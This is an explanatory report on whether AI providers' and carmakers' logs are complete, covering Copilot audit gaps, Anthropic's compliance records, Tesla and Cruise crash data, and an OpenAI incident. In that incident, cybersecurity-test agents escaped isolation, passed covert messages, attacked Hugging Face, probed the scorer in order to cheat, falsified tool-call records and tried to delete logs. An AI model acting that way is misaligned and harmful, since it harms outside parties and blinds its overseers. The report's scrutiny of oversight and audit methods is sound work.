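When a person opens a file directly in SharePoint, the Microsoft system that stores the documents, the audit log gets a "FileAccessed" entry, but when Copilot opens the file on that person's behalf, the log gets only a CopilotInteraction entry. Pistachio's post defends this design because recording that the user had opened the file directly would be odd. But the design left customers with no ordinary file-access entry to compare with Copilot's.

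Redmond points to two other sources: a compliance record of each Copilot exchange, kept in the user's mailbox, and a programming interface that returns the history of a user's AI interactions. If the mailbox record preserved Copilot's answer, anyone who read a summary of the salary file there could have told that Copilot had accessed the file. When Redmond examined these records after the fix, they listed the files consulted, but he thought Microsoft had recently changed their contents, so older records may lack the list. Microsoft also writes the mailbox records, so they are better suited to exposing an honest mistake than deliberate concealment.

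Redmond also notes that Copilot can use only information that the signed-in user could already reach, so the fault gave nobody access to additional files. But it hid how people used the access they had, which is most of what a company wants to know when it suspects an employee.

### Microsoft's decision not to notify customers

Korman asked Microsoft when it would issue a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft wrote back that it assigns CVEs "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that Copilot would receive the fix automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy. According to heise, Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

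Microsoft then gave a different reason for not issuing a CVE. It had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". Korman accepts that this follows Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. These statements come from Korman, who was in dispute with Microsoft, and his account is the main source for the company's reasoning. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* lists press coverage from that week, including a Register story whose headline called Microsoft "mum" on the subject.

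Microsoft's position makes sense for most security flaws, because the exposure ends once the company repairs its own servers, and a notice would give customers nothing to do. But repairing a fault in a log does not correct the old entries. Suppose a hospital had told a regulator in June 2025 that it held a record of every access to its patient files, including access through Copilot. Its new entries after 17 August would be right, but its June statement might still be false, and the hospital would have no reason to correct it unless somebody told it about the fault. Korman raises the same concern about organisations that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

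### The log loss of September 2024

Microsoft had been more open about an earlier logging failure. According to a notice that Business Insider saw, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents (small, non-AI programs that collect records from servers) disrupted the upload of log data between 2 and 19 September 2024. The loss affected services including Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks.

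Reports differ on when the disruption ended. Techzine dates Microsoft's investigation to 6 September and the fix to 30 September, while SC Media says the disruption lasted into early October and attributes it to a botched repair of another problem in the logging service. CISO2CISO, a site that republishes security news, reports Microsoft's explanation that the programs kept recording events in temporary storage on each machine but could not send them on. If that storage filled up before a restart, new entries overwrote the oldest.

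A Microsoft vice-president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had communicated with "all impacted customers". SC Media contrasts this with a report about at least two affected organisations, so the notices may not have reached everyone. Still, Microsoft did tell customers that their logs had gaps and roughly when the gaps occurred.

In the 2024 failure, the software recorded events and then lost them on the way to the log. A customer that normally sees thousands of sign-in entries a day may notice a sudden drop after such a loss, and numbering events as they occur would also reveal it. In the Copilot failure, the software did not write the file's name into the entry. Entries kept arriving at the normal rate with none missing from the sequence, so neither check would have revealed the problem.

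That may partly explain why Microsoft treated the two so differently. Missing sign-in records can stop security alerts from working, and customers are likely to notice and complain. The Copilot fault caused no visible disruption, and it was reported to Microsoft through a process for software vulnerabilities, where the main question is whether customers must do something to be safe in future.

### Testing a log with known actions

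Korman found the gap because he knew what he had asked Copilot to do and could compare that with the log. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, later made the same kind of comparison deliberately in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). They created an agent, changed its settings in ways that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive, and searched for them.

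On 2 September 2025, Datadog reported that four kinds of action left no log entry: changing how the agent authenticates its users, changing where it logs its conversations, sharing it with colleagues, and publishing a new version. Microsoft again rated the flaw "important" and had fixed all four by 5 October. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two of the four no longer appeared reliably in the log. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce that problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft decided that the log was working as intended and changed the documentation to match.

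A deployer can run a test like this in an afternoon, without the provider's help. Deployers should repeat it after updates, since a gap that was fixed can return. But the test covers only the actions the deployer tries. Copilot failed to log file accesses for some requests and not others, so a tester who made one ordinary request would have found nothing wrong.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic promise now

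Microsoft's phrase "all resources" describes what an entry should hold, but the same documentation does not guarantee that it will. Entries contain identifiers for each prompt and response, but not the text. The standard log excludes activity in other companies' AI applications, though customers can have Purview record it by turning on a pay-as-you-go service. An undated Microsoft training page, parts of which are out of date, adds that the log does not identify the user's device or cover Copilot in Teams meetings when transcripts are off.

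Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an agent called Cowork that does longer tasks with a user's files, on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's help page at the end of March 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in any of the three records available to business customers: audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API (an interface for downloading records). On the same page, Anthropic told organisations that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

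The Compliance API now covers Cowork and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this coverage as a test version, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* now describes it as stable for both. The events Anthropic lists for the separate audit-log export include sign-ins, invitations, chats, projects and file uploads, but still no Cowork sessions or tool calls.

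| Record | Contents | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview, Copilot entries | User, time, files accessed | 180 days by default; customers can extend it |
| Microsoft Purview, other companies' AI applications | Interactions, if the customer pays for logging | 180 days |
| Anthropic Activity Feed (part of the Compliance API) | Who did what and when, without conversation text | 6 years |
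| Anthropic transcripts, sessions on users' computers | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | 6 years, or the customer's own retention period; at most 30 days for organisations set up for HIPAA |
| Anthropic transcripts, Cowork sessions in the cloud | The same | No default period; deleting the session removes it |
| Anthropic audit-log export | Account, chat, project and file events | Last 180 days |

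Microsoft gives the 180-day default for log retention on a page about its security assistant. Six calendar months are always at least 181 days, so a deployer that keeps the default would fall just short of the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, once that requirement applies.

Cowork session transcripts have limits that matter in a dispute. For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic records the requests that reach its servers. It cautions in *Retrieve session transcripts* that these transcripts cover the exchange with Claude and "not what occurred on the device". If Claude ran a script that deleted a folder, the transcript would contain the command and whatever the script reported back, but it would not independently confirm which files were deleted.

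The Compliance API leaves out other activity altogether. It provides transcripts only to customers on the Enterprise plan, although Cowork is also available on the cheaper Team plan. It provides none for Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. If a company builds its own agent on Claude with an ordinary API key, the Compliance API doesn't provide the prompts or responses, so the company has to log them itself. Anthropic starts recording sessions on users' computers only when the customer enables the API, and does not fill in earlier periods. A firm that let its staff use Cowork on their own machines in March 2026 cannot now get those transcripts from Anthropic.

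The transcript does mark some gaps. Where a message is unavailable, it shows a placeholder with the reason, such as an expired retention period. This is better than Copilot's blank field, which looked like a normal result. But the reason "not_captured" is ambiguous. Anthropic warns that it does not prove that no record exists, because the company also uses it for content it withholds under its own data-handling policies.

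Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* states that a customer who pages through the Activity Feed correctly will receive every activity at least once. This promise covers only the delivery of activities that Anthropic has recorded. The feed provides no total count or checksum for the customer to check its copy against, and the customer can miss entries that arrive late unless it goes back over earlier periods.

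In June 2026, Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* described the feed as recording "every" action of the kinds it covers. By November, Anthropic had dropped that word and added some exceptions. For example, when a customer's retention policy deletes a chat, the feed does not record the deletion. Processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can also appear under the user's name, so an entry that names an employee does not always mean that the employee did anything.

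Since 24 September 2026 the feed has also left out file names, even in entries from before that date. Customers can still look up a name from the file's identifier until someone deletes the file. Anthropic announced the change in its documentation, and there is no sign of bad faith. But if a customer had saved fingerprints of its old entries, newly downloaded copies would no longer match them, and the customer would need the documentation to find out why.

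Anthropic has built a signed log of the kind that proponents want for agents, but uses it to record when its own staff view a customer's content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes the log as append-only and still in beta, with inclusion and consistency proofs that customers can check. The log does not cover Cowork. According to the page, an empty feed means nobody at Anthropic has viewed the content. The proofs cannot establish this, because a view that Anthropic's internal tools failed to report would never enter the log.

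Cowork customers can keep more of the record themselves in two ways. They can stream events to their own servers as they happen using OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. This protects the events from later loss or alteration by Anthropic, but Anthropic's software still controls what is sent, and Anthropic cautions that the stream does not replace audit logging. Customers can also run their own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork executes code, which gives them a record of what happened there from software that Anthropic did not write. This feature is in beta and covers only sessions on users' computers, not those in the cloud.

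## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: an outside check of a provider's transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 did so. Agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings, and most were looking for information about the automated scorer to get their cheating past it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

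OpenAI was both provider and deployer here, so it had no customer to answer to, but it let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Like most deployers, the researchers worked from records that the provider had written, selected and supplied. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they could check them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

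### Six days at OpenAI

The original plan was for two days. On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions, their results and the model's written reasoning. The researchers asked for more and got about 200. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Late on the last day, it also provided the message board's 1.2 million entries. The agents had split each file into many entries, so these made up a smaller number of messages and files, more than 70,000 in total.

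On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers tested the transcripts against the board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the transcripts showed agents writing only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, and the result suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

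The sample of 15 messages was small but sufficient to reveal a gap this large. If the transcripts had covered 95% of the attack messages, the chance of nine or more of the 15 being missing would have been less than one in 100 million.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead. A search for known signs of an intrusion tends to miss agents that contributed in ways nobody anticipated. Before the second visit, the researchers had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying a complete set would take much longer to assemble. After its own test confirmed the gap, OpenAI collected more transcripts and invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August.

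The new set held 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had used a simpler rule to select them, taking every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. The researchers could not run the search themselves, but they knew what it should return and could test the result. They learned only on this third visit that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

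The outside reviewers never had direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. OpenAI had locked away the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the reviewers could not run it. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. That would be a serious gap in a dispute over whether an instruction came before or after a deletion.

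OpenAI said that limits on time and computing power prevented it from reconstructing the times of the agents' actions, so the researchers estimated them. They found moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and interpolated between them. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from the others. The median error over about 139,000 predictions was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. However, the test overrepresents stretches with many known times, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. As a further check, OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, so the information still existed for at least those actions.

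Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. OpenAI had therefore supplied both the transcripts and the main tool for reading them. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review in their summaries. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

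### Tracing 100 messages

For the final check, the researchers drew another 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and had their analysis agents search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93. For six more they identified the agent that probably wrote the message, or the script that sent it, but not the action itself. They could not trace the last one. (The published breakdown lists seven partial matches, so one of the counts must be wrong.)

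The partial matches show how transcripts lose material. Three of the messages were sent after the last entry in their author's transcript, which had probably been cut short. Two came from one agent whose working environment had been reset to an earlier state, which also removed the recent part of its transcript. In its later reasoning, that agent mentioned messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

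Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board that week. The transcripts capture less of the activity, a bit over 90%, because most of them are missing small parts. A separate estimate, based on the timing of resets, put the loss from these missing parts at 3–4%.

This is the auditor's test for completeness, with the board in place of the delivery note. The board was only partly independent of the transcripts. It was stored by a different system, so a fault in a transcript would not also remove the message from the board, but OpenAI ran both systems. Agents could also write to the board, and on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, some had administrator control of the machines it ran on. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and saw little reason for agents to want to delete them. They think material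 changes to the copy are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

The check also provides little evidence about agents that avoided the board. OpenAI had used the board's address to select the transcripts, and the researchers drew their sample from the same board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face on its own, or exchanged files through an outside service, could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. The researchers found some communication outside the board and believe it was a small minority.

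### What a sample can rule out

The earlier spot check of 300 gateway deliveries is one case of a general rule. If the log omits a share *p* of all events, and the deployer picks *n* events at random from a record it trusts, the chance that all *n* have entries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest omission rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time, set that chance to 0.05:

```
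(1 − p)^n       = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p)   = ln 0.05  ≈ −3
p               ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If all 100 sampled events appear in the log, the deployer can be 95% confident that the log omits less than about 3% of such events. If the deployer samples 3,000 events and all of them appear, the limit falls to 0.1%.

Each missing event raises the limit, to about 4.7% with one missing out of 100 and about 12.7% with seven. The board sample had one message with no identifiable author and seven without an exact action. That sample alone therefore only just supports the claim that the agents in the set wrote over 95% of the messages, and it is compatible with transcripts that capture as little as 87% of them. The researchers' figures are reasonable best estimates, but the true shares could be somewhat lower.

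The 3/*n* rule also assumes that omissions are not concentrated among events the checker cannot see. A log might include every email that passes through the deployer's gateway but none of the files the agent uploads to outside websites. All 3,000 gateway checks would succeed, but the deployer would learn nothing about the uploads. The provider must also not know in advance which events the deployer will pick, because it could then make sure those events have entries.

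The board sample could expose a large gap in the transcripts but not a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had held back 120 of 1,200 relevant transcripts, each with an average number of messages. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed, because the chance that 100 sampled messages would include no more than one from a missing transcript is about one in 3,000. If OpenAI had held back only ten transcripts, the researchers would have had about an 80% chance of getting a result at least as good as the one they reported.

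### False entries in an honest log

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents themselves falsified, so that the recorded command or result differs from what actually happened. In one example, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of this kind.

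The agents' written reasoning shows that they tried it because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the secret string by the wrong route. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the string.

Nobody suggests that OpenAI's staff wrote or changed these entries. Its software logged what it received, and some of that was false. There is no sign that anyone changed the entries afterwards, so they had integrity, but they were not accurate. As with Copilot's blank field, signing the log would only have preserved the error. An honest provider can therefore hand over a signed log that is wrong about what its agent did.

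This incident is a second reason to doubt Zhao's assumption that logs never contain invented actions. A provider might invent actions to bill for more work, but here the false entries came from the agents. Tool receipts like Basu's would have helped only if the agents could not interfere with the program that issues them.

Most deployers' agents are much less likely to do this. These agents were working on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but some reduction is plausible.

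Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently ambitious falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They doubt that this happened, because the tests they saw were crude, far from an alteration that hides all evidence of itself, and they would have expected to find some attempts in between. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search thoroughly. In addition, the method the agents used required preparation that was visible in the transcript.

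The lack of intermediate cases is fairly good evidence because these agents usually shared their discoveries and copied one another's methods, but it is weaker evidence against a single agent having kept a discovery to itself. The automated search also missed some of the crude tests, including one by the agent that started the board, so the true number of affected transcripts is probably higher than 96.

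Some agents also tried to remove earlier entries. They edited log files they could reach, but the transcripts came from a separate logging system, and the researchers found no successful deletion up to 13 July. Keeping the main log out of the agents' reach seems to have protected existing entries, though it did not keep out false ones.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, is more reassuring. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the outside researchers found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but OpenAI does not say they do. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference. Someone who read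 only OpenAI's report would probably have concluded that the logs were intact.

### Hugging Face's record of the same days

Hugging Face investigated the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, published on 27 July, reports that the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July.

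noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these down by day:

| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

In Hugging Face's count, the busiest day was 11 July, when traffic on the agents' message board also peaked. This match is useful corroboration because Hugging Face compiled its count outside OpenAI. OpenAI and the outside researchers also agree on many details, often to within minutes. For example, both date the first command an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers to about 16:00 UTC on 11 July. That agreement is a weaker check on OpenAI because both accounts relied heavily on OpenAI's data.

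Even Hugging Face's timeline was not fully independent of the agents. The company reconstructed the agents' actions from logs they had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. OpenAI did not control those logs, but the agents may have been able to affect them. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's account also includes lines of code and evidence from its own systems, whereas OpenAI's is almost all text with a table of events at the end. Willison (2026) calls the Hugging Face timeline "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

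The two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. An alert two days later led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. By then OpenAI had held transcripts of the attack for more than a week without connecting them to the break-in.

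The transcripts, unlike Hugging Face's evidence, could show why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning differently. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the differing interpretations show why it helps to have an outsider read the provider's log, even when there is no other record of the agents' motives.

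The two reports also disagree on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent posted to the board on the morning of 10 July. The outside researchers report two, while OpenAI reports 14. The times match to within about a minute, so both are almost certainly describing the same event. Neither report explains the difference. It may come from how someone read or summarised the log, in which case a perfect log would not have prevented it.

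### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the researchers to quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others.

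METR had asked for more access than the three researchers got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. The three researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts for one week, but they could not run the main model, and training was outside their scope.

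Critics in online discussions argued that this should not be called an independent investigation, because OpenAI could edit the result and could decline to invite the same people again if it disliked what they wrote. Some wanted access modelled on air-accident investigations, with a neutral body that controls its own report. Others objected most to the dates, because agents had been using improvised message boards since May and later broke into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

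Wijk and colleagues had addressed part of this in their report. METR took no payment beyond the free credit, and they say OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when they asked. They state on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

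That admission is a good reason to be careful with the report's tone and emphasis, but a weaker reason to doubt its main findings about the records. The researchers reported the gap in the first set of transcripts and the false entries in 96 transcripts, both unfavorable to OpenAI. They also explained how they tested for completeness, so readers can judge the method.

The limits on scope are harder to make up for, because even a careful review of the July transcripts can't show what happened in other weeks. Who chooses and pays an outside checker also matters here, because for the message boards in May and June, and for the agents' break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account and on advisers it engaged, including the security company CrowdStrike.

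## Tesla and Cruise: crash records held by the maker

OpenAI chose to show its transcripts to outsiders, whereas carmakers often get requests for records from people suing or investigating them. A car that can steer itself records what its cameras detected and what its software planned, and may send some of this to its maker. After a crash, the injured people and the regulator want that record, and the maker may have to pay damages or fines because of what it contains.

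### The missing data from Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. The system controls speed and steering but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee looked away to pick up a dropped phone. The car went past the end of the road and hit a parked truck, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

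Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a file called a collision snapshot, which held what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then marked its copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers it did not have the data.

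About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center, a visit arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. A technician copied what he could from the computer behind the center screen and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, which ran Autopilot. The technician testified that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew this testimony and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An engineer testified for the victims that switching it on could start automatic processes, including software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

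By 2024 the lawyers were preparing for a trial without the snapshot. As a last attempt to find it, they got both computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer. The hacker objected that this could easily destroy evidence, and the two sides eventually agreed to let him extract the data himself. In October he searched a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the snapshot data, still marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the upload.

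The confirmation ruled out an innocent explanation, that the upload had failed. Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury. But a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The two accounts seem compatible only if Tesla stored the data in more than one place.

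Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay what the victims' side had spent recovering it. One of the victims' lawyers still believes Tesla withheld it intentionally. Smith called Tesla's handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that the company would never have hidden evidence that helped its case.

### What the snapshot showed, and the verdict

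The hacker turned the data into a video of what the car had detected. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the truck. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the car's speed as about 62 miles per hour, or 91 feet per second. At that speed, the car was about 1.9 seconds from impact in the first frame and 1.3 seconds in the later one.

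Smith argued that the video showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lead lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both treated the recording as accurate, so Smith's claim that it helped Tesla is plausible. But it also helped the other side, which weakens the claim that Tesla had no motive to hide it.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly. If so, makers have a strong commercial reason to be able to find their own records.

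The case is now before a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. That cap would be about $129 million, based on figures from 快科技.

Recovering the snapshot made the data available but did not independently confirm its accuracy, because Tesla's software had written it. The recovery was possible only because the police had kept the computer for more than five years. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. A hosted AI agent leaves no computer for the police to keep, so a deployer can get similar protection only by copying the log to its own storage as the agent works.

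### What Cruise left out of its reports

Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this. The next morning, its employees described the crash on a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

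NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise gave the agency the full video on 3 October and then filed its written report the same day. The form calls for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out everything after the car first stopped. Its follow-up report on 11 October had the same gap. Cruise first reported the dragging in writing on 3 November.

NHTSA could therefore have found the omission on the first day by comparing the video with the report. California's regulators had less to compare because Cruise did not share the footage of the pedestrian under the car with them, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the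 state the full video. Cruise lost its license to operate driverless cars in California and, Newsday reports, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

The copy of the video that Cruise gave NHTSA showed the dragging, but the description that Cruise's staff wrote left it out. A deployer runs the same risk if it accepts a provider's written summary of an incident instead of the log.

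Cruise settled with NHTSA in September 2024 for $1.5 million. The agency asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise also had to report every 90 days, for at least two years, on its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety measures. It reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Because Cruise did this review itself, the figure of four is also self-reported.

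In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It paid $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met its obligations for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California listed Cruise's cooperation and the departure of the employees responsible among its reasons for the agreement.

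These penalties, like those in pollution law, apply to false reports made to a government agency. A deployer misled in a similar way by its AI provider would probably have to rely on contract or fraud law, and would first have to discover what the provider had left out.

### The US crash-reporting order

Cruise's duty to report came from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies it names, currently 106, and covers two kinds of technology:

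- *Automated driving systems* do all of the driving, at least under some conditions. Cruise's cars used one.
- *Level 2 systems* steer and control speed, but the driver must stay attentive throughout. Autopilot in the Key Largo crash was a system of this kind.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. The 2025 version relaxed several of the rules:

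| Situation | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital, or is hit while walking or cycling | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if there is new information |
| A vehicle needs towing, with no other serious outcome | Report for both kinds of system | Report for automated driving systems only |
| Less serious crash of an automated driving system | Report every crash | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
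| No crashes to report that month | Confirm this in writing | No report |
| Two companies are responsible for the same car | Both may have to report | One reports, unless they have different information |

NHTSA defends the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. One-day reports required companies to have staff available at weekends, yet the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about serious crashes. These are good reasons, and nothing in the case suggests that four more days would have made Cruise's report more or less accurate.

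The last two changes in the table matter more for the completeness of the data. Companies previously had to confirm a month without crashes, and that statement could later be proved false. Now they send nothing, so a reader of the data cannot tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report one. Similarly, when the car's manufacturer and the developer of its driving software both reported a crash, either report could expose an omission in the other. NHTSA found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. That may well be true of ordinary crashes, but a second report is useful in the rare case where the first is missing or wrong.

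### Crashes the maker does not hear about

A company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. The order defines notice broadly, to include news stories, customer complaints and unverified allegations, but it does not require the company to collect the data that would reveal a crash.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, objects to this and cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it. The board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, found that Ford's data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening. NTSB (2026) lists makers' inadequate awareness of crashes among the safety issues in the two cases.

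NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Without a duty to identify and report crashes, a company can benefit under the order from knowing less. Consumer Reports wants that duty to apply to any company technically able to receive such data. The order's crash data also leave out mileage and fleet sizes, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

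Companies can also ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, including the written account of the crash, which is where Cruise left out the dragging. If a company redacts that account, other witnesses cannot compare it with what they saw.

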